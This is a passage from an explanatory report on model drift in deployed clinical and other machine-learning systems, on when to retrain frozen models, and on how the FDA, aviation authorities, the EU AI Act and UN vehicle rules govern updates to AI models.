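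However, the model had not become much worse at ranking patients. Of every 1,000 veterans in the first year, about 38 were admitted or died, and 18 of those were among the 100 the model flagged. In the last year the figures were 30 and 14. The model caught nearly the same proportion of these patients, but it still flagged 100 people when fewer were going to hospital. Flagging fewer people would have fixed this, but retraining would not have. Some of the "false alarms" may also have been patients who were just as ill but stayed away from hospitals during the pandemic.

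*A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* gives a similar warning. One of its accuracy measures fell from 0.881 in the first month to 0.777 over the full year, partly because insurers were denying fewer claims. The AUC, which does not depend on how common denials are, fell by only 0.035.

The AUC can also fail to show a real decline. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a Western Australian hospital's emergency patients from 2016 and 2017. They tested it on everyone who arrived over the next six years and compared it with copies retrained every three or six months.

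| Model | AUC | Average daily error in beds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.875 | 7.4 |
| Retrained every six months | 0.893 | 4.0 |
| Retrained every three months | 0.892 | 4.5 |

The frozen model's AUC was higher than the 0.860 it had on its original data, so anyone who monitored only that number would have seen no problem. But an error of 7.4 beds is 12% of the roughly 62 emergency patients the hospital admitted each day. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not change if every predicted probability were three percentage points too low, but the forecast for 208 arrivals would be about six beds short. A bed manager depends on calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies.

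Retraining every three months was no better than every six. The bed error in the retrained models also grew over the years, possibly because each retraining used all the earlier data and gave little weight to recent patterns. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* likewise reports a calibration error of 0.052 without retraining and 0.031 with weekly retraining. Both results come from simulations on stored records, where nobody acted on the predictions.

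Some models' performance declines slowly. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* tested models on Hong Kong patients from 2018. A model trained on data from 2008 had an AUC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for one trained on data from 2017. The best, at 0.881, used data from 2013, so newer data did not always help. These figures do not measure calibration, which is what worsened in Australia. *Implementation and prospective performance evaluation of an intraoperative duration prediction model* found that a model predicting how long operations would take showed no measurable decline over ten months of live use, though in Australia the largest gaps appeared only after several years.

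Different models can also degrade at different rates on the same data, so no general rate of decay exists. In *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, every model's AUC fell. By March 2019, a model that declined more slowly had overtaken the initial leader, and a neural network declined about twice as fast as that leader. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but cautions against reading this as the share of pathology tools that will get worse.

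Changes in how a hospital works may affect a frozen model's performance more than changes in the hospital's patients. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical systems whose weights and thresholds stayed fixed. Calibration often drifted before the AUC did, and the decline was more closely linked to missing or late inputs than to the mix of patients. The systems are anonymous and belong to one organisation, so others cannot easily check the finding. However, missing inputs are easy to count, and this can be done before patients' outcomes are known.

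A frozen model can fail immediately in a new place. Version 1.2 of Google's mammography system did well on past images from five British screening services. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran the same version live at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the data had shifted enough that they had to recalibrate its threshold. Updated models also need local tests. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the AUC of version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across four American health systems, but few of its many alerts were for true cases.

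### When to unfreeze a model

The main reason to freeze a model is that its validation results still apply to the weights in use. Staff can also learn the model's weaknesses, and an update cannot break answers they rely on. But a known fault will recur for as long as the model stays in service. For example, if a hospital's frozen model misses fractures in young children, the hospital can send every child's scan to a radiologist without changing the weights. But it needs a better model if nobody can tell in advance which scans contain the kind of fracture the model misses.

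A model that still meets its limits should normally stay frozen, because each update costs a full validation and may bring new errors. The team should unfreeze it when a limit that it set in advance is crossed, or when a serious fault has no workaround:

1. **Set two thresholds** before release, on a measure that matters to the people who use the system. A warning starts an investigation, and a stop suspends the model.
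2. **Find the cause** before changing anything. *High Time for Pathology AI* calls retraining an option after this investigation, "not an automatic response to every shift".
3. **Try the smallest sufficient repair.** A broken data feed needs a new connection. Kolla and colleagues suggest recalibration, which adjusts the outputs and leaves the rest of the model alone, for small, frequent shifts, and retraining for large, lasting ones.
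4. **Validate the candidate in full.** *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, requires the team to repeat every test it ran before the first release. A changed threshold or recalibration also makes a new version, with its own manifest.
5. **Release it in stages and keep the old version** ready to restore.

The Australian hospital could set a warning for when the model's daily error averages 5 beds over a month, and stop using the model if the average reaches 10. If patients' admissions are independent, chance would move the monthly average by little more than one bed, so a warning at 5 is unlikely to be a false alarm. In the frozen model's worst quarter, its error reached 13.1 beds. The weakest results across all measures came in early 2022, during the state's first major wave of COVID-19. Retraining at that point would have helped little, because the data contained few patients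 from the wave. The hospital would have done better to suspend the model and forecast beds by hand until it had enough new data to train and test a new version.

Outcomes may arrive too late for a stop threshold to protect patients. The veterans' score predicts events over 90 days, so a fault that begins in January may not be measurable until April. The team also needs warnings based on what it can see immediately, such as missing inputs or a sudden rise in the share of patients flagged.

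The rollback copy has to include everything in the manifest. An old checkpoint is of little use if the new release has converted the stored memories to a format the old code cannot read, or if the company has sold the GPUs it ran on. Rehearsing the rollback before each release would reveal such problems.

With a hosted model, a customer can roll back only until the provider retires the old version. A customer who switches 20 days into a 60-day notice period has 40 days to find out whether the replacement is worse and, if so, switch back, while one who switches on day 55 has five days.

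## Getting approval to change a model in regulated fields

A regulator approves a product based on tests of one version. If the manufacturer later retrains the model, those tests were done on weights that are no longer in use. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* describes this problem in medicine, where an algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from the version that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed.

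One option is for regulators to review every significant new version. This keeps the evidence current, but it takes time. Suppose a company could release an improved model every three months and each review takes five months. If it submits one version at a time, it can release four updates in two years instead of eight.

A regulator can instead approve a plan for later changes. The company may then release all eight updates without further review, as long as the plan describes each change and each version passes the plan's tests.

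Some regulators forbid a model from changing its weights while the product is in use. The manufacturer can still retrain the model in its laboratory, but must get the retrained model approved as a new frozen version.

### The three parts of a change control plan

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new submission to the FDA before it makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress made an exception for changes that follow a plan the agency has already authorised. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to write such a plan for an AI device. The FDA replaced it with a reissued edition on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review, and the new edition recommends the same three parts for a plan. Plans are optional, and a manufacturer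 can still submit each change separately.

The plan begins with a description of modifications. The 2024 text recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. For each one, the manufacturer states how often it expects to make the change, whether a person or the software will apply it, and whether every device will get the same version. The device must keep its intended use, but suitable changes include retraining to improve measured accuracy, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving results for a group of patients the approval already covers.

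For each change, the modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect new data, retrain the model, test its performance against specified pass marks, and release the update. The FDA expects the manufacturer to keep test data away from the people who develop the model, and asks what will prevent them from learning too much about a test set they use repeatedly. It also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. If a version fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it has to record the failure and abandon the change.

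The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change on its own, then how the changes affect one another. Suppose one planned change raises the threshold for an alarm and another lets the device accept noisier images. Each alone might lower sensitivity by one percentage point, but together they could lower it by more than two, because both would make the device more likely to miss faint signs of disease.

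The guidance is only advice, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a manufacturer departs from the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

### Retraining an imaging device under a plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that reads chest X-rays and moves those with a possibly misplaced feeding tube to the front of the radiologist's queue. The manufacturer wants to raise the software's sensitivity by retraining it and to support more makes of X-ray machine. The FDA gives no figures, so the ones here are invented.

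Suppose the original software flags 88% of misplaced tubes and correctly clears 90% of the others. The authorised plan allows retraining whenever the manufacturer has collected 20,000 new images. It requires a sealed test set of 600 images with misplaced tubes and 1,400 without, from hospitals that supplied no training data. Three radiologists decide the correct answer for each image. To pass, the new version must meet two conditions:

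- The lower end of the 95% interval for sensitivity is above 88%.
- The lower end of the 95% interval for specificity is also above 88%, so the true loss is unlikely to exceed two points.

The retrained version flags 558 of the 600 misplaced tubes, or 93.0%, with an interval from 91.0% to 95.0%. It correctly clears 1,256 of the 1,400 others, or 89.7%, with an interval from 88.1% to 91.3%. It passes both tests, so the manufacturer records the results in its quality system, updates the labelling, tells the hospitals and releases the new version without asking the FDA again.

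If the new version had flagged 540 misplaced tubes, its sensitivity would have been 90.0%, but the interval would have started at 87.6%. The manufacturer could not have released it, even though it would probably have been an improvement. A larger test set would have made such a gain easier to prove.

A year later, the manufacturer retrains again and uses a fresh test set of the same size. The version in service flags 558 misplaced tubes and the candidate flags 549, having lost 21 and gained 12. The candidate's interval starts at 89.3%, so it still beats the original device. But it is 1.5 points worse than the version in service, with an interval from a loss of 3.4 to a gain of 0.4. If the plan allows a loss of at most two points against the last version, the candidate fails because the interval extends past that limit. A plan that compared the candidate only with the original device would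 have let hospitals lose part of an improvement they already had.

An update that passes these tests can still cause negative flips. A related question on the FDA's list for manufacturers is whether they will rerun stored patient data on an updated model and tell users about any clinically meaningful differences.

### Changes that still need a submission

The guidance describes six hypothetical devices, each with at least one change that fits its plan and one that does not.

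| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity within a set margin | A claim to predict a crisis before it starts |
| Skin-lesion software | Phones whose cameras meet the plan's specification | Heat-sensing cameras, or a version for patients to use themselves |
| Ventilator advice | Retraining for patients with one condition at certain hospitals | The same retraining, tested against a different standard of truth |
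| Shoulder ultrasound | Better detection of abnormalities | A claim of better performance in some children |
| Feeding-tube software | Higher sensitivity and more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung as well |
| Cancer imaging with a drug | Faster detection without a set loss of accuracy | Patients outside the approved group, or a different dose |

A change can perform well and still fall outside a plan. In the feeding-tube example, the model detects collapsed lungs as accurately as it detects misplaced tubes, but the FDA has never reviewed its use for collapsed lungs. In the ventilator example, the plan included the change, and the manufacturer departed only from the agreed method of judging it. The manufacturer still needs to make a new submission, because the pass marks mean something different if it can choose another standard of truth afterwards.

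### Automatic updates and version control

The 2024 guidance uses "continuous learning" to mean changes that software applies automatically. The FDA says it will consider plans for these changes, weighing the device's risk and the agency's experience with such plans. It suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" for automatic updates and discuss them with the agency before applying for approval.

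A workable guardrail might let the feeding-tube software adjust its alarm threshold weekly, but only between 0.4 and 0.6, and only after an automatic test on sealed images. It could also stop all updates if the share of flagged images changed by more than a fifth. A plan for a device that changed all its weights after every patient would be much harder to write, because each version would need enough test cases to show that it was safe.

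If local learning adapts a model to the patients at each of 200 hospitals, the manufacturer has 200 versions to test and monitor. The FDA asks manufacturers to explain which local conditions justify a separate version, and the labelling should describe the version each hospital has.

The plan itself needs version control. The FDA's authorisation letter lists the plan's title and version number. In the FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), which covered the 2024 text, an agency analyst said that a device should have only one authorised version of its plan. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission, because otherwise a manufacturer could lower the pass mark after an update failed.

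The manufacturer also needs to keep records of the device's versions. Where the law requires a unique device identifier, each new version or model needs a new identifier. The agency asks how users will see which version produced a result, and whether the manufacturer has criteria for restoring an earlier version.

Another rule stops changes made under one company's plan from lowering the standard its competitors must meet. Many devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If that older product has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare its own product with the version the FDA authorised before any changes were made under the plan. It can use a modified version only if the FDA has cleared that version in a later submission.

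### How many devices use these provisions

Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had a change control plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. The FDA didn't publish its final guidance until December 2024, so nearly all these manufacturers wrote their plans using only the 2022 law and a draft of the guidance. The share may have risen since.

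Nobody has published an official count of devices that learn continuously. The FDA's public list of AI devices gives each device's maker, date and review panel, but not whether the device updates itself. In all six of the guidance's examples, the manufacturer tests the planned change before releasing it, so having a plan does not indicate that a device learns in use.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a form of lung scarring. The manufacturer updated this locked device under the plan that the FDA had authorised with the original. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity, and the protocol required a check that it was not meaningfully worse than the old one in any of the chosen subgroups. No patient could appear in both the training and test data.

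### Aviation

Aviation authorities currently expect a model's weights to stay fixed once it is in service. Engineers grade aviation software by the worst consequence of its failure, from design assurance level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). The level determines how much evidence the developer must produce.

The main European guidance is *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Its levels are separate from the assurance levels and describe how a system shares work with people. Level 1 systems assist people, and level 2 systems cooperate with them. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA will at first accept only models trained offline on labelled examples, and none in components at assurance levels A or B.

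The industry's draft standard has the same limits. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, the two bodies writing the standard, restricts the first edition to non-adaptive models at level C or below and says that requiring offline training reduces risk by preventing online learning. The presentation gave a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

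The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" systems, whose training is over, from "learning" ones, which keep adapting. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA's initial approvals will cover only learned systems. The agency's early work includes a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The FAA and the company agreed on what evidence would show compliance. They chose this function partly because it is at level D and the pilot makes the decision.

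None of this is a permanent ban. EASA published its first proposal for AI regulations in November 2025. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Until binding rules exist, EASA handles early applications individually through special conditions.

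EASA has also proposed a third edition of its guidance that covers reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. A developer can train a model by reinforcement learning on the ground and then freeze it, so reinforcement learning does not necessarily involve learning in flight.

#### Matching the trained model to the installed one

An aircraft may run a different model from the one its developers tested, even if the weights were frozen. Developers usually train the model on powerful workstations, but the flight computer has less memory and a different processor. To make the model fit, they may remove some weights, round the rest to fewer bits and compile the program for the new chip. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA requires developers to document each of these changes and show that it has not degraded the model's behaviour. EASA's guidance also separates implementing the trained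 model from verifying the inference model, which is the version that runs in use.

Suppose a landing aid uses a camera to estimate how far an aircraft is from the runway's centreline. Its developers train it with 32-bit numbers and convert it to 8-bit numbers for the flight computer. They could check the conversion like this:

1. Record a hash of the trained model and every setting of the conversion program.
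2. Run both forms on the same recorded images, with the converted form on the real flight hardware.
3. Compare their estimates image by image against a limit set in advance, such as half a metre.
4. Test the installed form against the original safety requirements, using independent data.

The last step is necessary because two forms can agree closely and both be wrong.

Even a large test can't rule out rare errors. If the two forms stay within the half-metre limit on all of 100,000 randomly chosen images, the true rate of larger differences could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, at 95% confidence. A camera that takes 20 images a second produces 1,200 during a one-minute approach. At that error rate, the two forms would differ by more than the limit on an average of one image every 28 approaches. Successive images are similar, so the bad ones would probably be clustered on fewer flights.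 Developers may therefore need a mathematical bound on the conversion error, or a monitor that checks the estimate against other instruments. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that regulators and industry are exploring both formal analysis and runtime monitors.

The match must also hold after maintenance. If the manufacturer replaces the processor or the development software, the earlier certification does not automatically carry over, and the manufacturer must work out which evidence still applies. The evidence EASA expects includes configuration control and performance monitoring, so even a frozen model needs supervision after approval.

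### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows high-risk systems to keep learning after deployment. Article 3 includes such systems in its definition of an AI system. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A later "substantial modification" requires a new assessment.

Under Article 3, a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Retraining does not automatically meet this definition. An unplanned update that leaves compliance and purpose intact would not need a new assessment, though the provider would have to test the system to know that.

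Article 43 adds an exemption for systems that keep learning. A change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. That description must also explain how the system will continue to comply. The exemption resembles the FDA's plan, but the Act does not prescribe the same three parts.

Suppose a provider sells a tool that ranks job applicants and learns every month from employers' decisions. The provider's documentation allows the ranking formula to change monthly, as long as equally qualified men and women appear on shortlists at rates within five percentage points of each other. If the gap reaches eight points, the change exceeds the documented limit. The provider must then stop or correct the change, or find out whether the tool needs a new assessment.

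Such a tool can also reinforce its own bias. Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and to deal with any feedback loops that remain. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants and are equally well qualified, but the tool's ranking leads employers to interview 90 from one group and 10 from the other. If employers hire a fifth of those they interview, they hire 18 people from the first group and 2 from the second. A model that learns from hires per applicant will rate the first group as nine times as suitable, while one that learns from hires per interview will rate the groups equally. The provider could also have employers interview a few applicants at random, to collect data unaffected by the ranking.

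The Act's exemption involves less outside scrutiny than the American one. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, including recruitment, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so no authority has to agree in advance that the planned changes are sensible or that the limits are tight enough. Medical devices generally follow the procedure in their own product law, which requires an outside body to be involved for all but the lowest-risk products.

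These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety laws. For aircraft and road vehicles, the Act leaves the detailed requirements to each sector's own rules. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* describes the agency's project to write such rules for aviation.

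### Road vehicles

In countries that use type approval, an authority tests a representative vehicle and the manufacturer then builds others that conform to it. UN Regulation 156 extends this system to software that changes after the sale. The EU has applied the regulation to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its software update management system, the procedures it uses to prepare, record and deliver updates. The certificate lasts for at most three years. For each update, the manufacturer must assess whether the change affects any system that has type approval, and record the assessment. If the change affects what the authority approved, it must get the existing approval extended or obtain a new one before releasing the update.

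Suppose a manufacturer retrains two networks, one that recognises speech for a car's entertainment system and one that recognises pedestrians for automatic emergency braking. The speech network doesn't affect any approved system, so the manufacturer can record its assessment and release the update. Emergency braking is covered by its own rule, UN Regulation 152. If the new pedestrian network changes the braking system's approved characteristics, the manufacturer has to go to the authority before releasing the update.

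An identifier called the RXSWIN links the software to the approval. The "X" stands for the regulation number, so the identifier for emergency braking would be R152SWIN. The manufacturer keeps a list of the software versions each identifier covers, with data for checking that the files are intact. The identifier changes when an update leads to an extended or new approval. An inspector can read it from the car to see which approval the software belongs to.

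The regulation also requires that a vehicle be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state if an over-the-air update fails. The manufacturer must inform the user about the update and ensure that the vehicle has enough power to complete it.

Regulation 156 does not mention machine learning, but its record-keeping requirements would be hard to meet if a car retrained its own braking network. The network's weights would soon differ from the files on the manufacturer's list, and two cars with the same identifier could brake differently. A manufacturer could more easily comply by collecting data from many cars, retraining one model centrally and releasing it as an ordinary update.

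The weak point is the manufacturer's initial judgement of whether an update affects an approved system. Approval tests cover a limited set of situations. A car with a retrained network might stop for the standard pedestrian dummy exactly as before but recognise wheelchair users less reliably. A manufacturer that looked only at the approval tests could conclude that nothing relevant had changed. It would be better to compare the old and new networks on a much wider set of recordings before deciding.

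### Too slow or too permissive?

Some critics worry most about delay. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a society of surgeons, warns that without well-designed change plans, regulatory bottlenecks could keep improvements from patients. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* argues that a single fixed approval does not suit AI because models evolve with new data. That reason does not apply to frozen models, but their accuracy can still decline as hospitals and patients change, and slow approval then keeps outdated models in use.

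Suppose the feeding-tube software processes images of 10,000 misplaced tubes a year. An update that raises its sensitivity from 88% to 93% would flag 500 more of them annually, so about 208 more would go unflagged during a five-month review. Radiologists would still read those images, but later than they should.

A review can also stop a harmful update. If an update lowered sensitivity by five points and nobody noticed for a year, the software would miss 500 more tubes. Assuming that a review catches every such update, it prevents more misses than it causes only if more than 29% of the updates that passed the manufacturer's own tests are harmful. If the fault would go unnoticed for five years, the figure falls to about 8%. The case for advance approval therefore depends heavily on how quickly the manufacturer would discover a mistake. It is stronger for a cancer test, whose errors may take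 years to appear, than for feeding-tube software, whose errors soon show up on another X-ray.

The opposite objection is that, under a plan, the regulator approves models that do not exist yet. The FDA reviews the procedure, but the manufacturer runs the tests and decides whether the new version has passed. When the manufacturer later makes another submission, the agency does not intend to re-review changes already made under the plan.

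Under this procedure, the manufacturer may repeat a failed test if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan, such as faulty testing equipment. This is reasonable when the cause is real, but it leaves the manufacturer some room to decide in its own favour. If an inadequate update has a 5% chance of passing on one attempt, it has almost a 10% chance with two. Recording every attempt and using fresh test data for the second would reduce the temptation to repeat a test until it succeeds.

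Outsiders may also find it hard to check an updated model. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe planned changes and performance requirements, but manufacturers can withhold trade secrets. Many summaries already omit basic information. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that summaries for only 45.8% of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 included patients' sex or their race and ethnicity. Without these details, a hospital cannot tell whether an update was tested on patients like its own.

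These objections apply to some changes more than others. A plan works well for retraining on the same task and the same kind of images, when doctors soon learn the correct answer, but it is a poor substitute for review when a change could cause harm that the planned tests do not measure. The FDA's rule that a device must keep its intended use roughly separates these two kinds of change, although even familiar retraining can have effects that nobody thought to test.

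There is little direct evidence on how approval rules affect outcomes. The count of plans shows how many manufacturers use them, and the Fibresolve validation measures one device's accuracy, but neither compares patients' health under different rules. Feng and colleagues' simulations do compare rules for accepting updates, but they use artificial data and leave out the doctors who act on a model's output. The AI Act's provisions have no results to study yet because they do not apply until late 2027.

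A regulator could begin to fill this gap by requiring manufacturers with plans to report every update they attempted, including those that failed, and how accurate each version was in use. It could then compare complaints, rollbacks and serious errors for these manufacturers' devices with those for similar devices whose updates it reviewed individually. Manufacturers choose whether to have a plan, so the two groups would differ in other ways. Releasing updates to randomly chosen hospitals first would give a fairer estimate of how each update affected patients.
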